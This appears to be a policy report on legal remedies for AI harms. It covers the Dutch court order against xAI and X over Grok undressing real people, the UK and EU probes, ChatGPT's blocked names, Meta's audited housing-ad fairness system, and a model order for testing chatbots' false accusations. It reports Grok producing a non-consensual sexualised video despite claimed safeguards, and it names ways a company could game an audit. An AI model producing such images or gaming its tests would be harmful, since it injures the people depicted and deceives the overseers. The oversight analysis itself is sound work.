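At the hearing, the companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and pointed out that their terms of service prohibited such images. They described the safeguards of 4 and 20 January and argued that the subscription requirement on the public account prevented people from generating images there anonymously. The judge asked whether the safeguards worked and did not treat the terms of service as an answer to that question.

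The companies' own case gave the judge reasons for doubt. They claimed both that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material and that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They also did not explain why the January measures covered the website and the chat feature on X but apparently not the standalone app.

Offlimits then supplied a counterexample: screenshots from a video that Grok had made on 9 March from a photo of a real person, placing that person in a sexualised context. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for consent, or that it had processed the person's data to do so. For an urgent ruling, the judge considered this enough to establish a breach of the GDPR.

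Because the companies denied the problem categorically, one video was enough to refute them, though it couldn't show how often the problem occurred. If the companies had instead claimed that Grok refused 99 out of 100 such requests, Offlimits would have needed a much larger test to contradict them.

The judgment quotes the companies' denial from the letter of 6 March, three days before Offlimits made the test video, but the judge also wrote that the denial and the video came on the same day. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) repeats the same-day claim. The Dutch original (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) contains the same discrepancy, so it isn't a translation error. It makes little difference to the reasoning, because the lawyers had written that the safeguards were in place and the video showed that they could fail.

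The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that the chat feature on X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient. A later refusal can't show that Grok never made the first video, and the company may have blocked those prompts in between. A refusal on X also doesn't show how Grok responds in the other places where people can use it.

The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted pictures of a fictional girl it said was about 14, one of them clearly sexualised but without explicit nudity. The judge could not establish that she was a minor and left the picture's legal status open, but still doubted the safeguards because users could test their limits. The companies admitted that they had not tested prompts specifying a child's age, because doing so was illegal. Any developer would face this obstacle, but without such tests the companies had no good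 basis for saying that the system could not produce such images.

Finally, the companies argued that users made the images and that Grok was only the tool they used. The judge replied that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was liable for them.

### What the companies had to do

The order of 26 March prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which Grok partly or fully undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also prohibits xAI from making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X's European company may not offer Grok on the platform while xAI violates either ban. For X's American company, this restriction covers only violations of the first ban, because the Dutch court had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed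 abroad.

The daily penalty payment and its cap apply to each of the three companies separately. If all three failed to comply, they would owe €300,000 a day and reach the combined cap of €30 million after 100 days. The judge observed that the companies would owe nothing if, as they claimed, they had made it impossible to create the images.

The daily penalty gives xAI a strong reason to eliminate the images but little reason to only reduce their number. If Grok made undressed images of a thousand Dutch residents a day and a new filter cut this to ten, xAI would still owe the full €100,000 a day. Removing the image-editing function would avoid the penalty.

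The order protects people who live in the Netherlands, but a user in Canada could upload a photo of someone who lives in Utrecht, so blocking only users in the Netherlands would not satisfy it. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI therefore has to withdraw the undressing function worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. The judge didn't say this explicitly, but it is a sensible reading, since it is hard to see how xAI could reliably check where every person pictured lives.

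All three companies must also explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. Jahangir reports that they had ten working days after service of the judgment to do so, although the order itself sets no such deadline for the letters. The letters do not appear to be public, and there is no public record of an appeal or a penalty payment. The companies may have complied or settled privately, or nobody may have tried to collect the penalties. It is impossible to tell which without a test of the system after the judgment.

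The later evidence is discouraging but inconclusive. In June 2026, WIRED found sexually explicit fakes of famous women among the public creations on Grok, some showing full nudity or sexual acts, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI was evidently still hosting such images five months after the January promises. But the images could have been made earlier, and the Dutch order covers these women only if they live in the Netherlands.

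### The British and European investigations

British law had a gap where Grok was still producing the images. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. On 3 February, the day Reuters published its results, Ofcom (2026) explained that the act generally does not cover a picture a chatbot makes without searching the web. The act does cover the picture if users can share it with other users of the chatbot, or if it is pornographic, in which case the provider has to keep children from seeing it.

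Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled images on its platform, but not the standalone chatbot's creation of illegal images. It considered a separate case against xAI over age checks for pornography. Age checks would have limited who could see the images, but would not have helped an adult whom Grok had undressed in an image. Two weeks later, City AM reported that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, intended to bring AI chatbots under the act.

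Data protection law depends less on where an image appears, because Grok processes a person's data whenever it edits their photo. The Amsterdam judge relied on this law for images of real people. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering Grok's safeguards and its use of personal data.

Ofcom tested Grok on X. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the regulator announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would use the service through accounts they controlled. Ofcom has not published the results, which could show whether the improvement on the public account lasted.

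According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proof that the user was an adult. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom dropped the child protection part of the case without making a finding, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

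The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is examining the spread of illegal images and, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026), the use of Grok in the systems that recommend posts. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

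Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission accepts this, X could no longer leave the chatbot out of its reports. That might reveal problems earlier, but somebody would still have to check whether the safeguards described in the reports work.

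Lawmakers have begun to prohibit the tools themselves. An EU ban on AI systems that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Minnesota has a similar ban, the first in the United States, and Drimble's *Rechter VS handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden ondanks verzet Musk* (2026) reports that xAI failed in September to have it struck down. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. The Dutch case supports that view, because Offlimits obtained an order under existing law within five weeks of applying. But Offlimits had to bring the case itself, and the gap in British rules shows that existing rules don't always cover the product that causes the harm.

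### ChatGPT's blocked names

A technical fix can also be too broad. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found several other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of sexual harassment.

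OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. The company did not publish a list of blocked names or explain how each had got there, so the link to a complaint is clearer for Hood than for some of the others. The names caused no error in OpenAI's interface for software developers. This suggests the company had added a filter to ChatGPT without changing the model, so an app built on the same model could still repeat the false story.

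This was a real version of the name filter imagined for Erik Brandt, and it had the same drawback. It stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but also from saying that he had helped expose the crime. The filter would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only false accusations.

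## What happened when a settlement set a measured target?

Meta met the numerical targets in its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements. An independent audit in 2025 confirmed that the system Meta built to meet them makes an ad's audience more balanced by race. But the ads also reached fewer people for the same money, and the settlement set no target for that.

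### The 2019 settlement

Facebook, now Meta, used to let advertisers choose in great detail who could see a housing ad. Its map tool let them draw a red line around an area and exclude everyone living inside it, according to *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, and agreed to restrict its ad-targeting tools. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit now have to declare what they are advertising. They can't target those ads by age, gender, ZIP code or "multicultural affinity", as Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes Changes to Housing, Employment, and Credit Ads* reports. They can still choose a location, but Meta's rules for developers, *Special Ad Categories*, require a radius of at least 15 miles in the United States,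 which makes it harder to single out a neighbourhood.

Facebook also had a tool that used an advertiser's customer list to find other users who resembled those customers. For housing, job and credit ads, it offered a modified version called Special Ad Audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that demographic bias persisted in the modified tool. This is not surprising, because if most of a landlord's tenants are white, people who resemble them in other ways will often be white too, even if the software never looks at race.

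The restrictions also didn't address a second source of bias, Facebook's ad delivery algorithm. Suppose a landlord aims an ad at 100,000 people but pays for only 2,000 showings. The algorithm selects which of those people see the ad, favouring those who seem likely to click. If white users clicked more often on similar ads in the past, the algorithm may show this one mainly to white users, although the landlord never asked for that. Researchers had demonstrated such skews in 2019 by running pairs of ads with neutral targeting, and later audits found them in ads for jobs and education.

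### What the Justice Department negotiated

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, in its first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and announced a settlement the same day. The suit challenged Meta's ad targeting options, its lookalike tool and its ad delivery algorithm. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act but a trivial sum for the company, so the settlement's value depended on what Meta had to change.

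Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and develop a new delivery system by December 2022. If the department found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. That risk gave Meta a reason to build a system that worked, which a penalty of that size could not have done.

The settlement did not prescribe how the system should work, and at first it set no numerical targets. The two sides agreed on those in January 2023, after Meta had built the system. They could therefore choose technically achievable targets, but Meta could also argue for targets it already knew it could meet. The Justice Department said the agreement ensured court oversight until 27 June 2026.

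### How the settlement measures a skewed audience

The system is called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears to someone, and compares two proportions for each demographic group. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The *variance* is half the sum of the differences between them, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative:

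variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad whose eligible audience is half men and half women, but 0.4 of its impressions go to men and 0.6 to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move roughly a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

The baseline reflects who already sees ads on Meta's platforms, which may differ from who is in an ad's target audience. Suppose an advertiser targets 500 men and 500 women, and over the past month the women saw twice as many ads as the men. The eligible ratios are then one third for men and two thirds for women. An ad that split its impressions equally between men and women would have a variance of 17%, while one that gave women twice as many impressions as men would have a variance of zero. *Addressing Discrimination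 in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the American non-profit Upturn, argues that a target should not depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past.

A 10% variance limit is also looser for small groups than it sounds. If Black users account for 13% of the eligible impressions, an ad with only 3% of its impressions going to Black users has a variance of 10%. It would pass the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, even though it was shown to Black users less than a quarter as often as the baseline implies. It would fail the stricter 5% threshold, but a large minority of ads don't have to meet that one.

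Meta reduces the variance by adjusting bids. Each time Meta can show a user an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads competing for that user. An ad's total score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $4, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.10. Its total is 0.30, and it loses to a rival with 0.32. If the ad has reached too few people like this user, the VRS might multiply the bid by 1.2, which raises the total to 0.34 and wins the auction. The system can also lower bids for groups that have seen the ad too often, and advertisers don't see either adjustment.

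Users report their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes. A Black user called Smith who lives in a mostly white area would probably count as white. If the algorithm showed housing ads to Black users like Smith but not to other Black users, the estimates could misstate the disparity. Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

### Targets, results and the reviewer

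The targets limit how many ads may be badly skewed. *Coverage* is the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is within 10% or 5%. The table gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024, from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that serves as the settlement's outside reviewer.

| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
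|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all eight tests, as it had passed the easier ones that applied at first. In the first reporting period, at least 72.2% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a racial variance of 10% or less, and Guidehouse found that 77.2% did. That share rose to 82.9% in early 2024 and 85.5% that summer. Few AI enforcement cases have produced a public series of measurements like this. The figures suggest that delivery kept improving after the system's launch, but they don't show how many ads would have passed without it.

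Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and pays it, although the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Every four months Meta sends it a table with the eligible and delivered impressions of each housing ad, broken down by group. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage. In the reports from June and October 2024, its figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but not that the table was accurate. Guidehouse does not run ads of its own to see who receives them. The settlement allowed for stronger checks, because Meta had to supply any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes about what that included.

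The reviews uncovered mistakes. Guidehouse tested Meta's sampling method on artificial data, and questions about the results led Meta to discover that some of its samples of eligible users were too small. Meta introduced a fix on 16 January 2024. In its June 2024 report, Guidehouse noted that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as another type, such as job ads. Guidehouse recalculated the results with those ads included, and Meta still passed.

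### What the 2025 audit found

Imana and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California tested the system from the outside by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two education programmes, insurance and financial services.

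The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter register, which records race and gender. Each audience list had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers used six ads with three audiences each and tested race and gender separately, which made 36 pairs.

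In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the racial variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5% with the VRS. The gender results improved less because the gender variance was already under 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs. If housing ads behave similarly, Meta could have met much of its gender target without doing anything, so the racial figures are the better test of what the settlement achieved.

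The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, since ads will tend to fall close to their own average. But Meta could not match every name on the lists to an account, and the accounts it did match were about 43% Black and 57% white, which independently supports the estimate. It would also be an odd coincidence for ads for things as different as golf and hair products to reach similar audiences unless something was making those audiences more alike.

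Along with the improvement, switching the VRS on reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average across all the pairs and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. The two ads in each pair ran on different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Differences in competition may have affected individual results, but random differences of that kind should largely cancel out over 36 pairs.

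A fairer system could have cost less, because much of the extra cost came from Meta's design. The researchers also divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, one for each combination of race and gender. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Landlords could not use this method themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or gender, but Meta could divide the budgets for them using the same estimates of race that the VRS relies on. An equal split of the money doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and the researchers don't present it as a finished replacement.

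### Jobs and credit, where there was no target

Meta applied the VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced this extension together with the launch for housing ads. The settlement's targets don't apply to job and credit ads, and Meta has not published its own targets for them.

Imana and colleagues compared the categories by running the hair product ad with each label. Without the VRS, 60–65% of its audience was Black. When the ad was labelled as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, a variance of roughly 13–18%, which is above the 10% limit for housing.

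This suggests that Meta made more effort where a court could check the result. But the comparison uses a single ad on three audiences and depends on the baseline. If the correct baseline were 50%, the job and credit ads would have a variance of 5–10%, which is within the limit. The account-matching figures make a baseline of 42% more plausible than 50%, but establishing how the voluntary version normally performs would take more ads.

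### What the target left out

Under the settlement, variance is measured in impressions, not people. If an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of its impressions go to women. If the baseline is also half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

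Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta can meet the 81% target for race while leaving 19% of ads above the 10% limit, and it may choose which ones. The researchers illustrated the effect with a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. Exempting a random 19% of the ads would exempt 19% of the impressions, but exempting the 19% with the most impressions would exempt 78.9%, or about 1.03 billion. The target for the 5% limit lets Meta exempt 39% of ads, which could account for 90.3% of impressions.

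These are political ads, and housing ads may be distributed differently, though the researchers cite Meta data that suggest a similar pattern. They have no evidence that Meta exempted its large advertisers. In Guidehouse's results, ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the broader group. This is mildly reassuring, but 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign. The researchers recommend that Guidehouse check directly, which it could do because Meta's table lists the impressions for each ad. They would also set separate targets for small and large advertisers.

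Meta can also reach the target by *levelling down*, which means showing the ad less often to the group that sees it most, without showing it more often to anyone else. Suppose an ad for a flat reaches 600 white and 400 Black users, and the baseline is an equal split. If Meta cuts the white audience to 400, the imbalance disappears, but 200 fewer white users see the ad and no more Black users do. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, the VRS similarly reduced the number of people reached in both groups. A rule that total reach must not fall would prevent this.

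The government's complaint alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Ebadolahi also criticises the targets for measuring sex and race separately, because this misses discrimination against combinations of groups. If Meta showed an ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, both variances could be zero even though no Black woman had seen it.

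The main result holds despite these gaps. The VRS made delivery more balanced by the settlement's measure, both in Meta's figures for real housing ads and in tests that Meta did not control. Neither Guidehouse nor the audit examined whether it helped anyone find a home. The lower reach is a reason to doubt that it did, since people can't respond to ads they never see.

### After 27 June 2026

There appears to be no public record of any extension of court oversight, or of what Meta did with the VRS after oversight was due to end. Public reporting had stopped long before then. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Five more four-month reporting periods ended before June 2026. In January 2026, the department's page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* contained only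 a title and a date from January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued to report privately.

The targeting restrictions seem to still be in place. Meta's developer rules, updated on 21 May 2026, still prohibited targeting housing, job and financial ads by gender or ZIP code. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company policies, last confirmed on 9 July that advertisers had to declare ads in these categories. But that requirement shows only that Meta still treats housing ads differently. Meta could keep it and switch off the VRS, and advertisers would notice nothing except perhaps a lower price. Meta has some reason to do that, because the system makes housing ads less efficient for its customers.

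Anyone with an advertising account could repeat the audit to check whether Meta has weakened the system or turned it off. The audit used 36 pairs of ads, which cost about $1,440 at $20 per ad, and it also took the researchers' time. If ads labelled as housing again had a racial variance above 10%, Meta would probably have made one of those changes.

The Justice Department may also be less inclined to bring another such case. In September 2026, NFHA (2026) said the Trump administration was moving to eliminate a 50-year-old legal standard for enforcing civil rights protections. The description fits disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. That was one of the two theories in the case against Meta. Fourteen state attorneys general responded with guidance that federal and state civil rights laws remain enforceable,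 so a state could still bring a similar case.

### RealPage and SafeRent

Two other American settlements over housing software restrict what an algorithm may use or produce but set no target for the outcome. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department accused the company of using confidential data from competing landlords to help them keep rents high. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least twelve months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

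Like Facebook's 2019 settlement, RealPage's settlement limits the data its system can use. Facebook's ad delivery remained skewed because other data could stand in for race. The restriction fits RealPage better, since sharing confidential data was a central part of the alleged offence. But RealPage could comply fully without rents falling, for instance if landlords follow one another's publicly advertised prices.

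SafeRent scores rental applicants for landlords. In a class action in Massachusetts, applicants with housing vouchers said the score relied on their credit history and did not account for the voucher, which would pay much of the rent. They argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In the 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to stop giving landlords a score for voucher holders for five years, unless an independent organisation validates a new one. It is easy to check whether a SafeRent report contains a score, but much harder to know whether more voucher holders now get a flat, because landlords can still see the credit history and may reject the same people without the score.

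## What would an order that binds behaviour contain?

An order binds a system's behaviour if the company violates the order whenever the system keeps doing the harmful thing, whatever banners or filters the company has installed. The German injunctions did this for particular sentences, and the Meta settlement did it for housing ads. No authority in the cases above has issued such an order for a chatbot's false statements about people in general.

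The model order below would apply to the chatbot that calls Erik Brandt an embezzler. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | What the company or tester must do | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The chatbot must not state or imply that an identifiable living person committed a crime, or faced charges for one, unless a reliable source supports it | Nobody can tell whether the company has complied |
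| Access routes | The limits apply to the website, the apps, voice mode and the interface for developers, in every language on offer | The company repairs the website and leaves the fault everywhere else |
| Baseline | The tester measures the rate of false accusations before the company changes anything | The company gets credit for a target it already met |
| Threshold | At most 1 in 1,000 answers about people may contain a false accusation, and at most 1 in 100 answers about people whom crime reports name but nobody accused | "Fewer errors" could mean almost anything |
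| Complaints | The company repairs a reported false accusation within seven days, and the tester checks the repair | The average looks good while the chatbot keeps accusing the same person |
| Independent tester | The authority chooses the tester and the company pays. The company does not see the questions in advance | The company grades itself, or trains the chatbot on the test |
| Retesting | The tester runs a short test after every update, and a full one every three months and after each new model | An update brings the fault back |
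| Over-blocking | The chatbot must correctly answer at least 95% of a set of questions about well-documented crimes | The company blocks names, or refuses every question about crime |
| Penalty payment | The company pays for each estimated false accusation above the threshold | Leaving the fault alone is cheaper than repairing it |
| Publication | The tester publishes its results and method within thirty days | Outsiders have to take the company's word |
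| End date | The order ends after two years if the chatbot has passed its last four full tests, including one on a new model. Otherwise it continues | The order expires while the fault remains, or outlives its purpose |

### Defining a false accusation

An order to "take reasonable steps" against false accusations would probably fail in an American court because it is too vague, as the FTC's order against LabMD did. A list of forbidden words would be precise, but the chatbot could make the same accusation in other words. The order therefore has to cover what an answer means, which people have to judge.

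Two graders could read each suspicious answer without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote it, with a third settling disagreements. Their guidelines should cover difficult cases in advance. If Brandt was a witness, "Brandt testified in an embezzlement trial" is harmless, but "Brandt was involved in an embezzlement case" should count as a failure even though it is true, because many readers would take it as an accusation. Fiction that a user asked for and translations of text the user supplied should not count as failures.

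The graders also need a way to decide whether an accusation is true. The simplest rule is to treat it as false unless the company produces a reliable source within, say, ten days. The tester then doesn't have to prove that thousands of people have never committed a crime, and the company can contest each failure.

The clause on access routes responds to two cases in which a restriction covered one route but not another. OpenAI's block on certain names worked in ChatGPT but not in its interface for developers, and X restricted Grok's public account while people could still make the images elsewhere. The order can't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded, but it can hold the company responsible for every service it still runs.

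An order can require a company to measure its own baseline, which the company may not know. Canada's privacy offices found that OpenAI had never measured how accurate its models were about people. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might avoid finding out because plaintiffs now use internal research as evidence that a company knew about a harm. It reports that some companies are cutting that research to reduce their legal risk.

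The framework draws on nearly 100 past remedies, from privacy settlements to tobacco litigation. Some of its authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in chatbot cases, so they are not neutral about how strict remedies should be. But they acknowledge that an order to measure a behaviour is harder to carry out than an order to stop it. They think regulators and attorneys general should handle such orders, because private claimants can rarely supervise a company for years.

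### How many tests are enough?

If the chatbot makes a false accusation in a share *p* of its answers about people, the chance that *n* independent tests produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no false accusation in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

If no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. The table shows this limit and how many false accusations could still occur each day if people ask the chatbot a million relevant questions a day.

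| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence | False accusations a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

The upper limit is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test result. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but finding no failures in 300 tests does not rule out 10,000 false accusations a day.

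Requiring a perfect score can fail a chatbot that meets the order's limit of 1 false accusation in 1,000 answers. A chatbot that makes three in 10,000 is well within that limit, yet it would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 41% of the time. With 10,600 tests, the tester can allow up to five failures and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same chatbot would pass that larger test about 90% of the time.

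All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the tester picks 300 people and asks about each in ten different wordings, the 3,000 questions are not independent, because a chatbot that accuses someone falsely in one wording is more likely to do it in another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per person and *ρ* measures how strongly the results for one person are correlated, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ten questions per person and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 tests give only as much information as about 545 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.55%. The tester would do better to ask one question about each of 3,000 people.

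### Questions that resemble real use

A test supports conclusions only about the kind of question the tester asked. If the tester asks about film stars while users ask about their neighbours, 3,000 clean answers are little evidence of how the system handles questions about neighbours. The company should therefore give the tester a random sample of real requests about people, with the users' details removed. The tester can then swap in other people with a similar public profile, so the company doesn't know whom the test will cover. Sampling by request also gives the most weight to the questions people ask most. This avoids one of the loopholes in Meta's settlement, which counted every ad equally, whatever its size.

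Even when the sample is representative, the overall error rate can hide a group that the chatbot treats badly. Suppose 1% of requests concern people like Brandt, whose names appear in crime reports although nobody accused them of anything. The chatbot makes false accusations in 5% of its answers about them and in 0.01% of its answers about everyone else. The overall rate is then about 0.06%, well below the limit. The model order therefore sets a separate threshold for that group. To check it, the tester needs about 1,060 extra questions, again allowing five failures.

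Neither threshold protects Brandt personally, because all the permitted failures could be about him. The complaints clause is meant to protect him. After he reports the false story and the company fixes the problem, the tester asks about him 300 times in varied wordings. If the story never reappears, it probably occurs in fewer than 1% of answers to such questions. Chapman and colleagues recommend something similar for user reports generally, with fixed deadlines, a way to escalate complaints and a reply to the person who complained.

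None of this measures what happens when somebody tries to make the chatbot fail. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, 10,600 random questions have about a 1% chance of including it. A determined user will search for that wording, and anyone can copy it once it is online. Testing for misuse therefore needs skilled people with, say, forty hours to try to break the system. They would report which wordings worked, how often each one worked when repeated, and how long the company took to block it. They couldn't turn this into an error rate, because nobody knows how many other wordings would have worked.

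That second kind of testing is less important for false accusations, because someone who has to trick a chatbot into calling Brandt a thief could have written the lie himself. It matters far more for sexualised images of real people, which most users couldn't make without the tool.

### Gaming the test

The tester should write new questions for each round and use ordinary accounts, because the company could train the chatbot on the answers to questions it already knew, or treat the tester's accounts differently if it recognised them. After each round, the tester can publish the questions so that the company and outsiders can check the grading.

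Chapman and colleagues add that auditors should have no financial reason to certify compliance. Under the model order, the company still pays for testing, as Meta did in the housing case, but the authority chooses the tester and decides whether to retain it. Imana and colleagues report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already calling in 2023 for "adversarial audits" of Meta's system that would be fully independent of the company. The researchers' own audit later showed that outsiders could do this with ordinary advertising accounts, and a public chatbot is even easier to test from outside.

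A company could also pass the test in March and release a worse model in April. Chapman and colleagues want audits to follow the company's product cycle, but a full test after every small change would be excessive. A short test of 300 questions has a 95% chance of detecting an update that raises the rate to 1%, but only a 45% chance of detecting one that raises it to 0.2%, twice the limit. The full test every three months is therefore still necessary.

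The easiest way to cheat on the test would be to refuse every question about crime. The clause on over-blocking prevents this by adding a second set of questions about people the chatbot should discuss: convicted politicians, acquitted defendants, witnesses, and whistleblowers like Brian Hood, whose name ChatGPT once could not write. Refusing one of these questions counts as a wrong answer. With 400 such questions, the tester can measure the share of correct answers to within about two percentage points.

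### Paying for the excess

A flat daily penalty like the one in the Amsterdam case is reasonable for images that should never exist. It is less suitable for a chatbot that no company can make perfect, because the company would owe the same amount after a partial repair.

The model order charges the company for each false accusation above the limit. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions about people a day and makes a false accusation in 0.3% of its answers. That is 3,000 false accusations a day, 2,000 more than the limit allows. At €20 each, the company owes €40,000 a day. If it halves the rate to 0.15%, the excess falls to 500 and the daily charge to €10,000. The charge per accusation has to be high enough that fixing the fault costs the company less than continuing to pay.

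Because a sample's failure rate can differ from the chatbot's true rate, the order should also specify what happens in doubtful cases. A chatbot exactly at the limit would average about 11 failures in 10,600 tests. It would have less than a 5% chance of producing 17 or more, so 17 is a fair threshold for charging the company. Five or fewer is a pass. A count from 6 to 16 leads to a second sample, and the company pays nothing until the result is clear.

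Asking the test questions is cheap, and most of the cost is in grading the answers. If software picks out the 5% of answers that connect a person with a crime, and two graders each spend five minutes on every one of those, 10,600 tests take about 90 hours to grade, plus some spot checks of the answers the software passed over. That is negligible for OpenAI but a real expense for a start-up, so small companies could object that they can't afford the testing.

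A lower standard for small services is defensible. A chatbot that answers 1,000 questions about people a day and makes false accusations in under 1% of its answers makes fewer than ten a day, while one that answers a million and just meets the 0.1% limit makes a thousand. The small company could therefore start with 300 tests. ScaleUp can't retrain the models behind NOVA AI, but it could meet such a limit by switching to a better model, adding web search or declining questions about private individuals.

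### What European authorities could order

The EU has recently created most of the powers such an order needs, but under a law that doesn't require ordinary chatbots to be accurate about people.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The side-by-side text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* shows that the AI Office could already supervise the first group under the old version, but did not have sole responsibility for it. The AI Office is now responsible for ChatGPT, Le Chat, DeepSeek's chatbot, Grok on X and Google's AI Overviews.

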